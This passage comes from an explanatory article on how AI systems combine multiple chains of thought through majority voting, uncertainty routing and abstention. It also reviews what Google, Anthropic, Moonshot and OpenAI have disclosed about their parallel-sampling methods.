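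The model hadn't finished answering some of the questions that the system declined. For Qwen3-1.7B on MATH, 69% of the chains on declined questions had run out of tokens, compared with 27% of all chains. The answer-matching program also misread some of this model's complete answers on GSM8K, and correcting that raised its majority-vote accuracy from 73.0% to 90.8%. Declining is sensible in both cases, but with a longer token limit or a better matching program, the system would have answered many of those questions.

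### What developers disclose

Google's 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models described a method called uncertainty-routed chain of thought. The model writes 32 chains, and the system returns the majority answer if agreement is above a threshold. Otherwise, it returns the answer from greedy decoding. Google set the threshold for each model using validation questions. On MMLU, Gemini Ultra scored 84.0% with greedy decoding, 85.0% with a majority vote over 32 chains and 90.0% with routing. GPT-4 improved from 84.2% with greedy decoding to 87.3% with routing, but a majority vote alone gave it the same gain.

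Later descriptions of commercial systems are less specific. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA using the equivalent of 256 samples and a learned scoring model, which selects an answer instead of counting votes. Anthropic said that the released model did not include this method. Moonshot's November 2025 notes on Kimi K2 Thinking describe a heavy mode in which the model writes eight attempts at once and then draws on all of them to produce the final result, but the notes don't include a rule for settling disagreements.

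OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 says that the "pro" setting uses parallel compute, but it does not disclose the number of chains or how the system combines them. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 says that Deep Think produces several hypotheses and critiques them before answering, but it does not give an aggregation rule either. None of these four documents says whether the product declines to answer or warns the user when its chains disagree.
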